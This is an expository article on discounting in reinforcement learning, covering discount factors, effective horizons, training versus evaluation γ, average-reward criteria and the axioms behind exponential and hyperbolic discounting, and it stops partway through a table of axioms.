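# Discounting in Reinforcement Learning: Time Preference, Hyperbolic Discounting and the Inference of Human Goals

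## What a discount factor is and what it is used for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. An action often affects rewards at many later times, so the agent must be able to compare a small reward soon with a larger one later. The usual method is to multiply a reward's weight by a fixed number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. A reward t steps away therefore has weight γ^t, which is written as the discount function d(t) = γ^t. This is called exponential discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a model of utility that the economist Paul Samuelson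 published in 1937.

Textbooks usually justify the discount factor γ as a mathematical convenience that keeps infinite sums finite. But engineers also tune it to make training more stable, it can represent the risk that a task ends early, and economists use it to model how people value the future. People's actual choices often fit a different, hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and slowly later. This difference matters when inferring what people want from their behaviour.

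### A corridor with two rewards

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

A robot starts in room 0, at one end of a corridor, with two possible actions. "Take" gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the task. "Walk" gives no reward and moves the robot to room 1, from which it can only keep walking. When it reaches room 10, ten steps from where it started, it receives a reward of 2 and the task ends.

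A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares the return to the present discounted value of a stream of payments. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and the Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In room 0, Q(take) is 1 and Q(walk) is 2γ^10. For a robot that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the value of room 0 is (1 + 2γ^10)/2.

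Nobody has to add up whole runs to find these numbers. The value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows, and the Bellman equation states this for every state at once. For the best possible policy it reads

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In the corridor one can solve it from the far end. Room 10 is worth 2, room 9 is worth 2γ, room 8 is worth 2γ², and so on back to room 0, where the robot compares 1 with 2γ^10.

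The two rewards are worth the same to the robot when γ^10 = 0.5, or γ is about 0.933. The robot takes the reward of 1 if γ is lower than this and walks to the reward of 2 if it is higher, so choosing γ means deciding how much delay a gain is worth. For example, the distant reward of 2 is worth 0.70 in room 0 when γ = 0.9, and 1.20 when γ = 0.95.

### Finite sums and a solvable equation

Many tasks, unlike the corridor, never end. Suppose one heating controller earns 1 at every step forever and a better one earns 2. Both totals are infinite, so the plain sum cannot rank them. If no reward is larger in size than r_max and γ is below 1, the discounted sum cannot exceed r_max/(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.9 the two controllers score 10 and 20. Discounting also makes it possible to solve the Bellman equation by putting any guess at the values into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess,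 and repeating. Because the update multiplies future values by γ, the largest gap between any two guesses shrinks in each round to at most γ times its former size. This makes the update a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and every starting guess converges to it. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to cut any initial error a hundredfold, while γ = 0.99 requires 459 rounds for the same guarantee. At γ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds, and the first controller's equation becomes V = 1 + V, which no finite number satisfies.

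Tasks that always end do not need discounting to keep the return finite. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point for agents that receive a single reward for success at the end of an episode (one complete run of the task), where the return is finite even at γ = 1. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, discounting multiplies all returns by the same factor and does not change how policies rank. But if episodes can stop early, discounting favours quick success and can change the ranking. For example, at γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.8 after 50 steps scores 0.48, while one that succeeds with probability 0.75 after 10 steps scores 0.68, so the policy that fails more often ranks higher.

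Whether an agent should prefer earlier rewards depends on the task. Without discounting, a robot that receives a reward of 1 for leaving a maze has no reason to prefer a route of ten steps to a route of a thousand. The designer can make it prefer the shorter route by setting γ below 1 or by subtracting a small penalty from the reward at each step. The second method makes the preference for speed part of the reward.

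Endless tasks can also be handled without discounting, by maximizing the average reward per step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, argue for this approach in tasks where the agent keeps returning to the same states and the problem itself doesn't determine γ. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value times (1 − γ) approaches the average reward, so discounting with a high γ can approximate it. However, the long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens only once. If the corridor robot stops for good after collecting its reward, its average is zero whichever reward it chose. If instead it starts again in room 0 after each collection, taking the 1 every time earns 1 per step, while walking to the 2 earns 2 every eleven steps, or about 0.18 per step. Walking is then the wrong choice at every γ, so the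 figure of 0.933 applies only to the version of the task that ends.

### Horizon, half-life and the length of a step

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and researchers call this number of steps the effective horizon. It is a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, but rewards beyond it still count. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and about 37% of the total weight lies at that distance or beyond. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that covers all but a share ε of the total weight. For exponential discounting this is log_γ(ε), rounded up, which gives 299 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05.

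The half-life, perhaps the easiest of these measures to picture, is the delay that halves a reward's weight. It equals ln 0.5 / ln γ, which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life in steps | Steps that cover 95% of the weight | Value of walking in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 29 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 59 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 1.81 |
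| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 1.98 |

When γ is close to 1, small changes to it have a large effect on the effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the horizon, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten. No value below 1 is safe for all tasks. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Adding rooms to the corridor is enough to create such a task. At γ = 0.99, the robot gives up on the reward of 2 once that reward is 69 steps away.

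All of these figures are in steps, and the designer chooses how long a step lasts. For an agent that acts fifteen times a second, γ = 0.99 means a half-life of under five seconds. For one that acts once a day it means ten weeks, and for one that acts once a year, most of a human lifetime. We therefore can't tell how patient an agent is from its discount factor without knowing the step length. If a new step is n times as long as the old one, the new factor is γ^n. A factor of 0.95 a year corresponds to about 0.99986 a day. If an engineer makes a robot act twice as often without changing γ, its half-life in seconds is halved.

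### Discounting as a chance of ending

Suppose the robot does not discount, but has a 5% chance of breaking down at each step. It reaches room 10 with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so walking earns an expected 1.20. This is exactly the value of walking for a robot that never breaks down and discounts at γ = 0.95.

If the agent has probability γ of continuing at each step, it survives to collect a reward t steps away with probability γ^t. The expected undiscounted return with this risk therefore equals the discounted return without it, term by term. Fedus and colleagues state this as an equality of Q-values for every policy, state and action. They express the risk as a hazard rate λ, the risk per unit of time that the agent or the reward will disappear before the reward is collected. If λ is known and constant, the probability of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ), and γ = 0.99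 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.01 per step.

So if an agent maximises expected return, nobody can tell from its choices alone whether it is impatient or allowing for a constant risk. The equality holds only on average, since in any single run the fragile robot gets either 2 or nothing, never the average of 1.20. It also requires the risk to be the same everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a single γ may misrepresent the risk where the chance of ending depends on the state or the action. For example, if one room has a weak floor, the robot should walk around it, but a uniform discount gives it no reason to. The risk must also be known, because uncertainty about λ produces curves that are not exponential.

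### When the uses conflict

Dewanto and Gallagher separate discounting that belongs to the problem from discounting that belongs to the solution method. Discounting belongs to the problem when there is a real chance of shutdown or a real preference for earlier rewards. Money is the clearest example of such a preference, because a sum received today can earn interest. In that case, γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, or about 5.3% for γ = 0.95. Some researchers also argue from axioms that a rational agent should discount at a constant rate. In all these cases, γ represents a fact, or at least a claim, about the world or the agent's preferences, so its value can be right or wrong.

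Designers very often choose the discount factor γ simply because it makes the algorithm work. Distant rewards depend on everything that happens in between, so estimates that include them are noisy. Lowering γ reduces the noise but introduces a systematic error. When data is scarce, it can also act as regularisation, which guards against fitting accidents of the sample. A high γ can also require much longer runs. One way to sample states for a discounted objective is to run the agent for a random number of steps that averages 1/(1 − γ). That average is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, where the standard deviation is almost as large.

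Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents on a small navigation task using Q-learning, a method that estimates Q-values from experience. They tried a range of discount factors and judged the results by average reward. Higher values of γ slowed learning, but values that were too low led to worse policies. The lowest γ at which the best policy under discounting was also the best by average reward was about 0.83, and a value near it gave both fast learning and a good result. This threshold is hard to compute even when all the transition probabilities and rewards are known, and in their other experiments it changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards. In practice, a designer has to find a workable γ by trial.

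Several of these uses can arise in one problem. Suppose the corridor is one wing of a large building that the robot must learn to navigate, each step takes a day, and the robot has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. Its owner could earn 5% a year at the bank, which means a factor of about 0.99987 a day. The risk and the interest both belong to the problem, and multiplying their factors still gives a γ of about 0.99. The engineer, who has time for only a few training runs, has good reason to train at 0.9. But at 0.9 the robot takes the reward of 1 and passes up an option worth 1.81 to its owner, so no single γ suits both the engineer and the owner. One remedy is to use one number for training and another for judging the result. Researchers in effect already do this. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers typically train an agent on discounted reward and then report its undiscounted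 total over episodes of fixed length.

### From behaviour back to rewards

So far the rewards were known and the behaviour followed from them. With people, we usually observe the behaviour and have to infer the rewards. Rawat contrasts reinforcement learning, where somebody specifies the reward, with economics, where the analyst has to recover a person's utility from their choices. In machine learning, this second task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which takes observed behaviour and produces a reward function that would explain it.

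To get from one to the other, the observer needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns rewards into actions. A common one is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × Q-value), so better actions are more likely but not certain. It is used instead of perfect optimality because a single mistake would refute a perfectly optimal model. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows it approaches perfect optimisation. With α = 5 and the same rewards, a person in the corridor would walk about 73% of the time if γ = 0.95 and about 18% of the time if γ = 0.9.

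The Q-value depends on the discount factor, so the observer has to make an assumption about it. Suppose she sees someone walk on 73% of the time, knows that α is 5 and that the near reward is worth 1, and wants to know what the far reward is worth to that person. Her estimate is 3.43 if she assumes γ = 0.9, 2 if she assumes 0.95, and 1.32 if she assumes 0.99. All three fit what she saw equally well. Leaving discounting out of the model still assumes a value, γ = 1, which gives an estimate of 1.20.

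## Discounting as an aid to learning

The owner and the engineer of the corridor robot wanted different discount factors. The owner's is an evaluation γ, which is used to judge the finished policy and equals 1 if the owner judges by total reward. The engineer's is a training γ, which the learning algorithm uses. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that the training γ should often be lower than the evaluation γ, even when computing time is unlimited.

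### Why a short horizon helps when data are scarce

Suppose an agent does not know the transition probabilities. It tries every action in every state n times, estimates the probabilities from the counts, and computes the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. With only two tries per action, many of the estimates are far off by chance. A plan that looks many steps ahead depends on a long chain of these estimates, so a policy can do very well in the estimated model and badly in the real environment. This is overfitting, as when a flexible curve passes through every point of a small sample.

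Jiang and colleagues make the comparison precise by counting the policies that could be optimal, for fixed rewards, under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy (if there are no ties), which takes the largest immediate reward in each state. As γ rises, no policy drops out of the set, and for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A lower γ therefore leaves fewer policies that the agent could wrongly choose because of misleading data.

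The price of a lower γ is that the agent ignores distant rewards that matter to the owner. Both effects appear in a bound on the planning loss, which is the largest shortfall, over all starting states, between the learned policy and the best one when the evaluation γ scores both. If rewards are known and lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ R_max [ 1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ) ] + [ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² ] √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n ),

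where |Π| is the number of candidate policies at the training γ. The first term is the bias from the short horizon: R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. It vanishes when the training γ equals the evaluation γ. The second is the estimation error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

If H is the effective horizon of the evaluation γ, h is that of the training γ, and |Π| is treated as fixed, the bound has the form R_max(H − h + ch²), where c is proportional to 1/√n. It is lowest at h = 1/(2c), so four times as much data doubles the best training horizon, until h reaches H. However, the bound is very loose. For ten states, two actions and 95% confidence, c falls to 0.1 only after about 2,700 samples of every state-action pair. The best h is then five steps, and with H = 100 the bound guarantees a loss of at most 97.5 R_max, when no policy can lose more than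 100 R_max. The bound is therefore useful for predicting the direction of the effect, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation γ at 0.99. They gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of data and tried training values of γ from 0 to 0.99. On average, the best training γ lay between 0.4 and 0.65. This value rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost all of the individual MDPs. The agent could choose a good γ by cross-validation, computing a policy on part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

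Values as low as 0.5 are probably due in part to the test problems. In these MDPs each action leads at random to one of five states, so few choices have lasting consequences. In the corridor from the previous section, by contrast, the robot chooses wrongly at any γ below 0.933, however much data it has.

A related effect appears when the agent has a perfect simulator but too little time to search with it. On a benchmark where a robot looks for valuable rocks, the best search depth was always intermediate, and increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. If the model is accurate and the search complete, a short horizon can save computing time but cannot improve the policy. Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of the rewards and transitions that keep the loss from a short horizon small in that case, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow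 Planning*.

### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

Many agents use temporal-difference learning instead of building a model. After each observed step from s to s′, this algorithm moves the estimate V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′). Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering γ in this algorithm has exactly the same effect as keeping the evaluation γ and adding a penalty on the square of the estimated value.

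The proof is a rearrangement. The update is proportional to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Taking out a factor γ/γ_eval leaves

(γ_eval/γ) r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − [(γ_eval − γ)/γ] V(s).

The first three terms are an ordinary update at the evaluation γ, with all rewards scaled up. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, just as a penalty of (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ) times V(s)² would, so lowering γ is a form of regularisation. The factor taken out only changes the learning rate. With γ_eval = 0.99, using γ = 0.9 increases rewards by 10% and gives the penalty a weight of 0.05. Using γ = 0.5 raises that weight to 0.49.

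The equivalence also suggests that the method should fail when the data cover the states unevenly. The penalty acts on a state only when the state appears in the data, so rarely visited states, whose estimates are the least reliable, are penalized the least. In experiments averaged over 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids, Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ reduced the error substantially when data were scarce, but helped less when coverage was uneven. A standard penalty on the size of the parameters gave about the same improvement on these grids, so the only special advantage of discounting here is that every algorithm already has a γ to adjust.

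They also trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and judged them by undiscounted total reward. With the full 200,000 steps, the best training γ was around 0.99, and with fewer steps lower values generally did better. The pattern varied considerably between robots, and they advise searching for γ again for each task and amount of data. Some large projects instead raise γ on a schedule during training, which fits the finding that more data support a longer horizon.

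### When the horizon is too short

The opposite mistake is easy to make, because many practitioners leave γ at 0.99 by default. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that controls an algorithm searching for a hidden string of n bits. Each guess reveals only how many bits are correct (a benchmark called OneMax). At every step the agent chooses how many candidate strings the algorithm tries. The agent's reward is the gain in correct bits minus the number of guesses, so the undiscounted total is a natural measure of success.

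A good policy needs about 67 steps for 50 bits and about 150 for 100 bits, while γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. The researchers suspected that this was why performance fell behind as the strings grew. They tested five values of γ with two algorithms: DDQN, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly from the returns of sampled runs. The table shows the average number of guesses per bit for the best policy each combination of γ and algorithm found with the plain reward.

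| Training γ | DDQN, 100 bits | DDQN, 300 bits | PPO, 100 bits | PPO, 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.71 | 8.21 | 6.61 | 8.51 |
| 0.99 | 6.44 | 8.62 | 6.67 | 8.53 |
| 0.995 | 5.86 | 7.20 | 6.26 | 8.40 |
| 0.9998 | 5.51 | 6.13 | 6.54 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 6.03 | 6.64 | 8.49 |
| Optimal policy | 5.31 | 5.75 | 5.31 | 5.75 |

For DDQN, the longer horizon removed most of the gap. Learning was still fairly unstable, though, and the steadiest results came from using γ = 0.99 and adding a negative constant to every reward to encourage exploration. Combining the two remedies made results worse. On 100 bits, the altered reward led to 5.44 guesses per bit at γ = 0.99 and 5.63 at γ = 1, where learning was also much slower. One possible reason is that adding a constant b at every step shifts values by up to b/(1 − γ), which is 100b at γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. But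 this explanation predicts that the network's gradients explode at γ = 1, and Nguyen and colleagues measured them and found that they did not, so the cause is still unclear.

With the plain reward, PPO gained almost nothing from a longer horizon. The variance of its returns stayed near 20 at γ = 0.99 and rose steeply without discounting. A lower γ suppresses this noise, but noise can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also did badly at low γ, and a search over seven of its settings, including γ, made training steadier without finding better policies on the larger problems.

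### Letting γ vary with the state

If the right γ depends on how reliable the agent's estimates are, it may differ from one state to another. A robot in mid-stride can predict its next second fairly well, while one that has just stumbled cannot. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, train a small neural network to choose a γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. (Some theorists derive state-dependent discounting from axioms about preference, but here it is purely a learning technique.)

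Training such a network only to reduce the error between V(s) and r + γ(s)V(s′) fails because γ(s) is part of the target. The network can reduce the error by lowering γ(s) everywhere, which makes the target depend less on uncertain future values, without learning anything about the states. In a test on a navigation task, γ(s) settled at about 0.911 and barely varied between states. AdaGamma instead adjusts γ(s) until r + γ(s)V(s′) matches the return over several steps (five in the main experiments), computed with a separate reference γ that the network cannot directly change. On the same task, the learned γ(s) averaged 0.971 and varied about fifteen times as much.

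Wang and colleagues compared this with a fixed γ of 0.99, using five training runs per method. With SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, the average score of a simulated humanoid rose from 5,371 to 6,908. The average for a simulated four-legged robot rose from 3,101 to 4,130, but this is much weaker evidence because the standard deviations were 748 and 1,155. The gains with PPO were smaller in absolute terms, for example from 412 to 477 on the humanoid. In a four-week trial with about a million users of the JD Logistics platform, AdaGamma chose which coupons to offer and produced more orders per user than ordinary SAC, at nearly the same total subsidy cost.

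Fixing γ at the average of the learned values did worse than AdaGamma in every case, so a better constant does not explain all of the improvement. But a simpler rule that adjusts one γ for all states reached 6,606 on the humanoid, achieving about four-fifths of AdaGamma's improvement there. The accompanying theory covers small problems in which γ(s) is held fixed, and does not show that a varying γ always beats a constant one.

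### One reward at the end

Image generators and language models are often trained with a single reward for the finished product. A diffusion model, for example, produces a picture by removing noise from a random image in many small steps. Earlier work on fine-tuning these models usually set γ = 1, which gives every step equal credit for the result. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower γ because the early steps have little influence on the final picture, and because that picture is hard to predict while the image is still mostly noise. With 50 steps and γ = 0.95, for instance, the reward would have a weight of only 0.08 at the first step. The discount directs the learning signal to the steps where it is most informative, and does not reflect a preference for getting the picture sooner.

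Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer choose how long to go on, so discounting favours quick success, as it does in any task whose episodes vary in length. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step. At γ = 1 the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, so any gain in accuracy justifies any amount of reasoning. Even γ = 0.9999 strongly favours short reasoning, because a correct answer is then worth 0.90 after 1,000 tokens but 0.37 after 10,000. Reasoning for 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 therefore raises the expected return only if it makes the model more than about two and a half times as likely to be right.

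Discounting can also favor longer answers. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead of 0, discounting shrinks that penalty as the answer gets longer, so a model that is likely to fail earns a higher expected return by delaying. A trained model may follow the objective's incentives only roughly, but they suggest that a designer who wants shorter reasoning should normally keep γ = 1 and penalize length separately. This makes the trade-off explicit and applies it equally to right and wrong answers.

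### Tasks that never end

A continuing task has no final total by which to judge a policy. If policies are compared by their discounted value, averaged over the states each one visits, their ranking does not depend on γ.

Let d(s) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state s, let r̄ be its average reward per step, and let J be the average of V(s) weighted by d(s). Now average both sides of the policy's Bellman equation over d. The rewards average to r̄. The values of the next states average to J again, because one step later the policy is still spread over the states in the same proportions. So J = r̄ + γJ, and therefore

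J = r̄/(1 − γ).

Changing γ multiplies every policy's score J by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Each reward counts toward J with weight 1 from the state where it arrives, γ from the state one step earlier, γ² from the state before that, and so on, for a total weight of 1/(1 − γ) regardless of when it arrives.

For example, suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two loops that start and end at the same junction and take two steps each. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second. The right loop gives 0 on the first step and 3 on the second. At γ = 0.3, the discounted return from the junction is 1.10 for always going left and 0.99 for always going right, so a discounting robot goes left. But the discounted return averaged over the positions each policy visits is 0.71 for left and 2.14 for right. These values are the average rewards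 per step, 0.5 and 1.5, divided by 1 − γ = 0.7.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, conclude that researchers should maximise average reward in continuing tasks. An optimisation problem needs a single score for each candidate policy, but discounting gives each policy a separate value in every state. This is enough when the agent can store a separate choice for every state, because some policy is then at least as good as all others in every state. A neural network shares parameters across states, so improving its choices in one state may make them worse in another. Among the policies it can represent, there may be none that is best in every state, so the designer must decide how much each state counts. Weighting the states by how often the policy visits them makes the objective equivalent to average reward.

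A designer can avoid this by fixing a distribution of starting states and maximising discounted value from there. The objective is then a single number that does depend on γ. However, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) objects that the solution then also depends on where the agent started, which should hardly matter to a system meant to run indefinitely.

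The better defence of discounting is that planning with a high enough γ gives the right policy anyway. For example, an agent might have to choose between a single reward of 5 now and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now. The stream is worth 1/(1 − γ), so it is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.8. It also has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0 for the single reward. A policy that stays optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell. Amit and colleagues recount that he showed in 1962 that every finite MDP has a threshold above which planning with any γ gives a policy with the best average reward. Blackwell optimality is a more demanding standard than having the best average reward. In the corridor that ends, both rewards give a long-run average of zero, but only walking to the 2 is Blackwell optimal.

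But, as with the longer corridors, no γ below 1 is high enough for every task. If the single payment is 500 instead of 5, γ has to exceed 0.998. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) points out that learning often becomes unstable at such values. Raising γ works best when the action gap, the difference in Q-value between the best action and the next best, is large. With γ = 0.999 and rewards of about 1, Q-values are near 1,000, while a mistake that loses one reward changes them by 1. The network must be accurate to about a tenth of a percent to detect the mistake.

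Recent theory gives some support to discounting as a way to reach an undiscounted goal. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, show that ordinary Q-learning can solve average-reward problems if the discount factor and the learning rate follow a suitable schedule. The number of samples needed to estimate the best average reward to within ε grows as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times the data. For finding a policy that achieves this average, the number grows as 1/ε⁵, compared with 1/ε² for a more complicated method that does not use this schedule. The results assume a table with an entry for every state and action, and a simulator that can sample all of them, so they do not resolve the objection about neural networks.

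### What a training γ says about preferences

In all these cases, the useful training γ depends on factors such as the amount of data, the noise in the returns, the length of an episode or the choice of algorithm, so it is not evidence of anyone's time preference. In the experiments on random MDPs, the evaluation γ was always 0.99, while the best training γ was far lower and rose with the number of runs. An observer who mistook the training γ for the owner's discount factor would wrongly conclude that the owner becomes more patient as the engineer collects more data.

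## Exponential discounting as a theory of rational preference

An evaluation γ, unlike a training γ, can be a claim about what someone prefers. Economists and computer scientists have therefore asked whether a rational agent has to discount exponentially. When Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937, he did not argue that rational agents must follow it. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson's paper was mainly about measuring utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) quotes Samuelson's warning about the "arbitrariness of these assumptions". Later authors tried to justify the formula by deriving it from simpler conditions on preferences.

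### From axioms to a discount factor

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered endless streams of consumption, with one item in each period, and asked what follows if a person's preferences between streams satisfy a few simple conditions. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a corrected version of his analysis. Let (a, x) be the stream that starts with item a and continues with stream x, so that everything in x arrives one period later. The central condition is stationarity:

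(a, x) ≽ (a, y) if and only if x ≽ y,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". If two streams begin with the same item, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period does not change which stream is better.

Another condition, separability, requires that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on what comes later. This condition is easy to violate. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. This diner may prefer pasta then pizza if the third dinner is pasta, but pizza then pasta if the third dinner is pizza. An MDP can represent such tastes if the state records the previous dinner, because the reward may depend on the state.

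Under some technical conditions, stationarity and separability imply that the utility of a stream can be written as U(a, x) = u(a) + γU(x), where a is the first item, x is the rest of the stream, and u(a) is the utility of a single item. Applying this equation repeatedly gives u(x₀) + γu(x₁) + γ²u(x₂) + …, which is Samuelson's formula.

Impatience means that if a is better than b, then (a, b, x) is better than (b, a, x). Under the formula, the two streams differ in utility by (1 − γ)(u(a) − u(b)), so the person is impatient exactly when γ is below 1. Koopmans showed that impatience follows from his conditions, at least for broad classes of streams, so he did not need to assume it. It follows because even an endless stream must have a finite utility, which rules out a γ of 1 or more.

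However, Koopmans applied his conditions to every possible stream, which also forces u to be bounded, and he had not foreseen this. Suppose u grows by 6% a year along some stream and γ is 0.95 a year. Each discounted term is then about 0.7% larger than the one before, so the sum is infinite. At 5% growth the terms shrink and the sum is finite. Bleichrodt and colleagues allow unbounded utility by keeping only streams whose sufficiently remote future has little effect on preferences, which excludes streams like the one growing at 6%.

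### Why a restarted discount function must be exponential

Stationarity concerns how an agent compares streams at a single point in time, while time consistency concerns whether it keeps to its plans as time passes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) showed that an agent that uses the same discount function d(t) at every moment, always counting t from the present, has consistent plans only if d(t) is exponential.

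The proof needs only two rewards. Offer the agent a reward of x after t steps or a larger reward of y after t + 1 steps. It is indifferent when y/x = d(t)/d(t + 1). Once t steps have passed, the delays are 0 and 1, and it is indifferent when y/x = 1/d(1). If these two break-even ratios differ, we can choose y/x between them, and the agent will prefer one reward at the start and the other at the end. Time consistency therefore requires

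d(t + 1)/d(t) = d(1) for every t.

Since d(0) = 1, this gives d(t) = d(1)^t, which is exponential discounting with γ = d(1). Conversely, if d(t) = γ^t, bringing all rewards n steps closer divides every weight by γ^n, which leaves the ranking of the rewards unchanged.

Suppose the corridor robot starts ten rooms before room 0 and discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2. At the start, the reward of 1 is ten steps away and worth 0.33, while the reward of 2 is twenty steps away and worth 0.40, so the robot plans to walk past the smaller reward. When it reaches room 0, the smaller reward is worth 1 and the larger one 0.67, so it takes the smaller one. People's preferences often reverse in a similar way.

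An inconsistent agent can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that may stop at any step and collect a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. If the agent gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next one and ignores all later rewards, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step.

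### Weights that depend on the date

Strotz's result assumes that the agent restarts its discount function at every moment. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let the weights depend on the agent's age. If d_k(t) is the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t, they prove that its plans are consistent exactly when

d_k(t) = c_k d_1(t) for all dates t from k onwards,

where c_k is a positive number that may depend on the agent's age but not on t. The agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it gets older, but it must keep their ratios the same. Rescaling has no effect on its choices, while a change in any ratio would reverse some choice between two rewards, as in the proof above.

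Many consistent agents therefore do not discount exponentially. For example, an agent might care equally about every reward up to a fixed date and not at all about later ones. Its horizon shrinks as the date approaches, but it never has a reason to change its plan.

An agent can also give a reward at date t a weight of 1/t². At date 1, a delay of one step cuts a reward's weight by 75%. At date 100, it cuts it by only 2%. The weight of each date is fixed from the beginning, so the agent doesn't change its plans as time passes. At any date t, about half of the remaining weight lies beyond date 2t, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends weights of this kind because they combine consistency with a growing horizon. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that people also become less short-sighted with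 age.

An agent with a hyperbolic discount curve can still be consistent over time if it fixes the curve to calendar dates and never restarts it. But such an agent violates stationarity, because shifting two reward streams by one period can change which it prefers. The case for exponential discounting therefore also assumes that the date alone should not affect how an agent trades off rewards. This seems reasonable for a machine that may run at any time, but less reasonable for a person, because people age.

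### Adding uncertainty

Most of the economic derivations assume that outcomes are certain, but actions in an MDP can have random results. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore starts from preferences over prospects. A prospect is a starting state with a complete plan for what to do from there. He also assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the date or on earlier events, except through the state. The table lists his seven axioms, where p, q and r are prospects or lotteries over prospects.

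| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | If the agent prefers p to q, it does not prefer q to p. |
| Negative transitivity | If the agent does not prefer p to q and does not prefer q to r, it does not prefer p to r. |
| Independence | If the agent prefers p to q, it still does when the same chance of r replaces part of each. |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some lottery between p and r is better than q and another is worse. |
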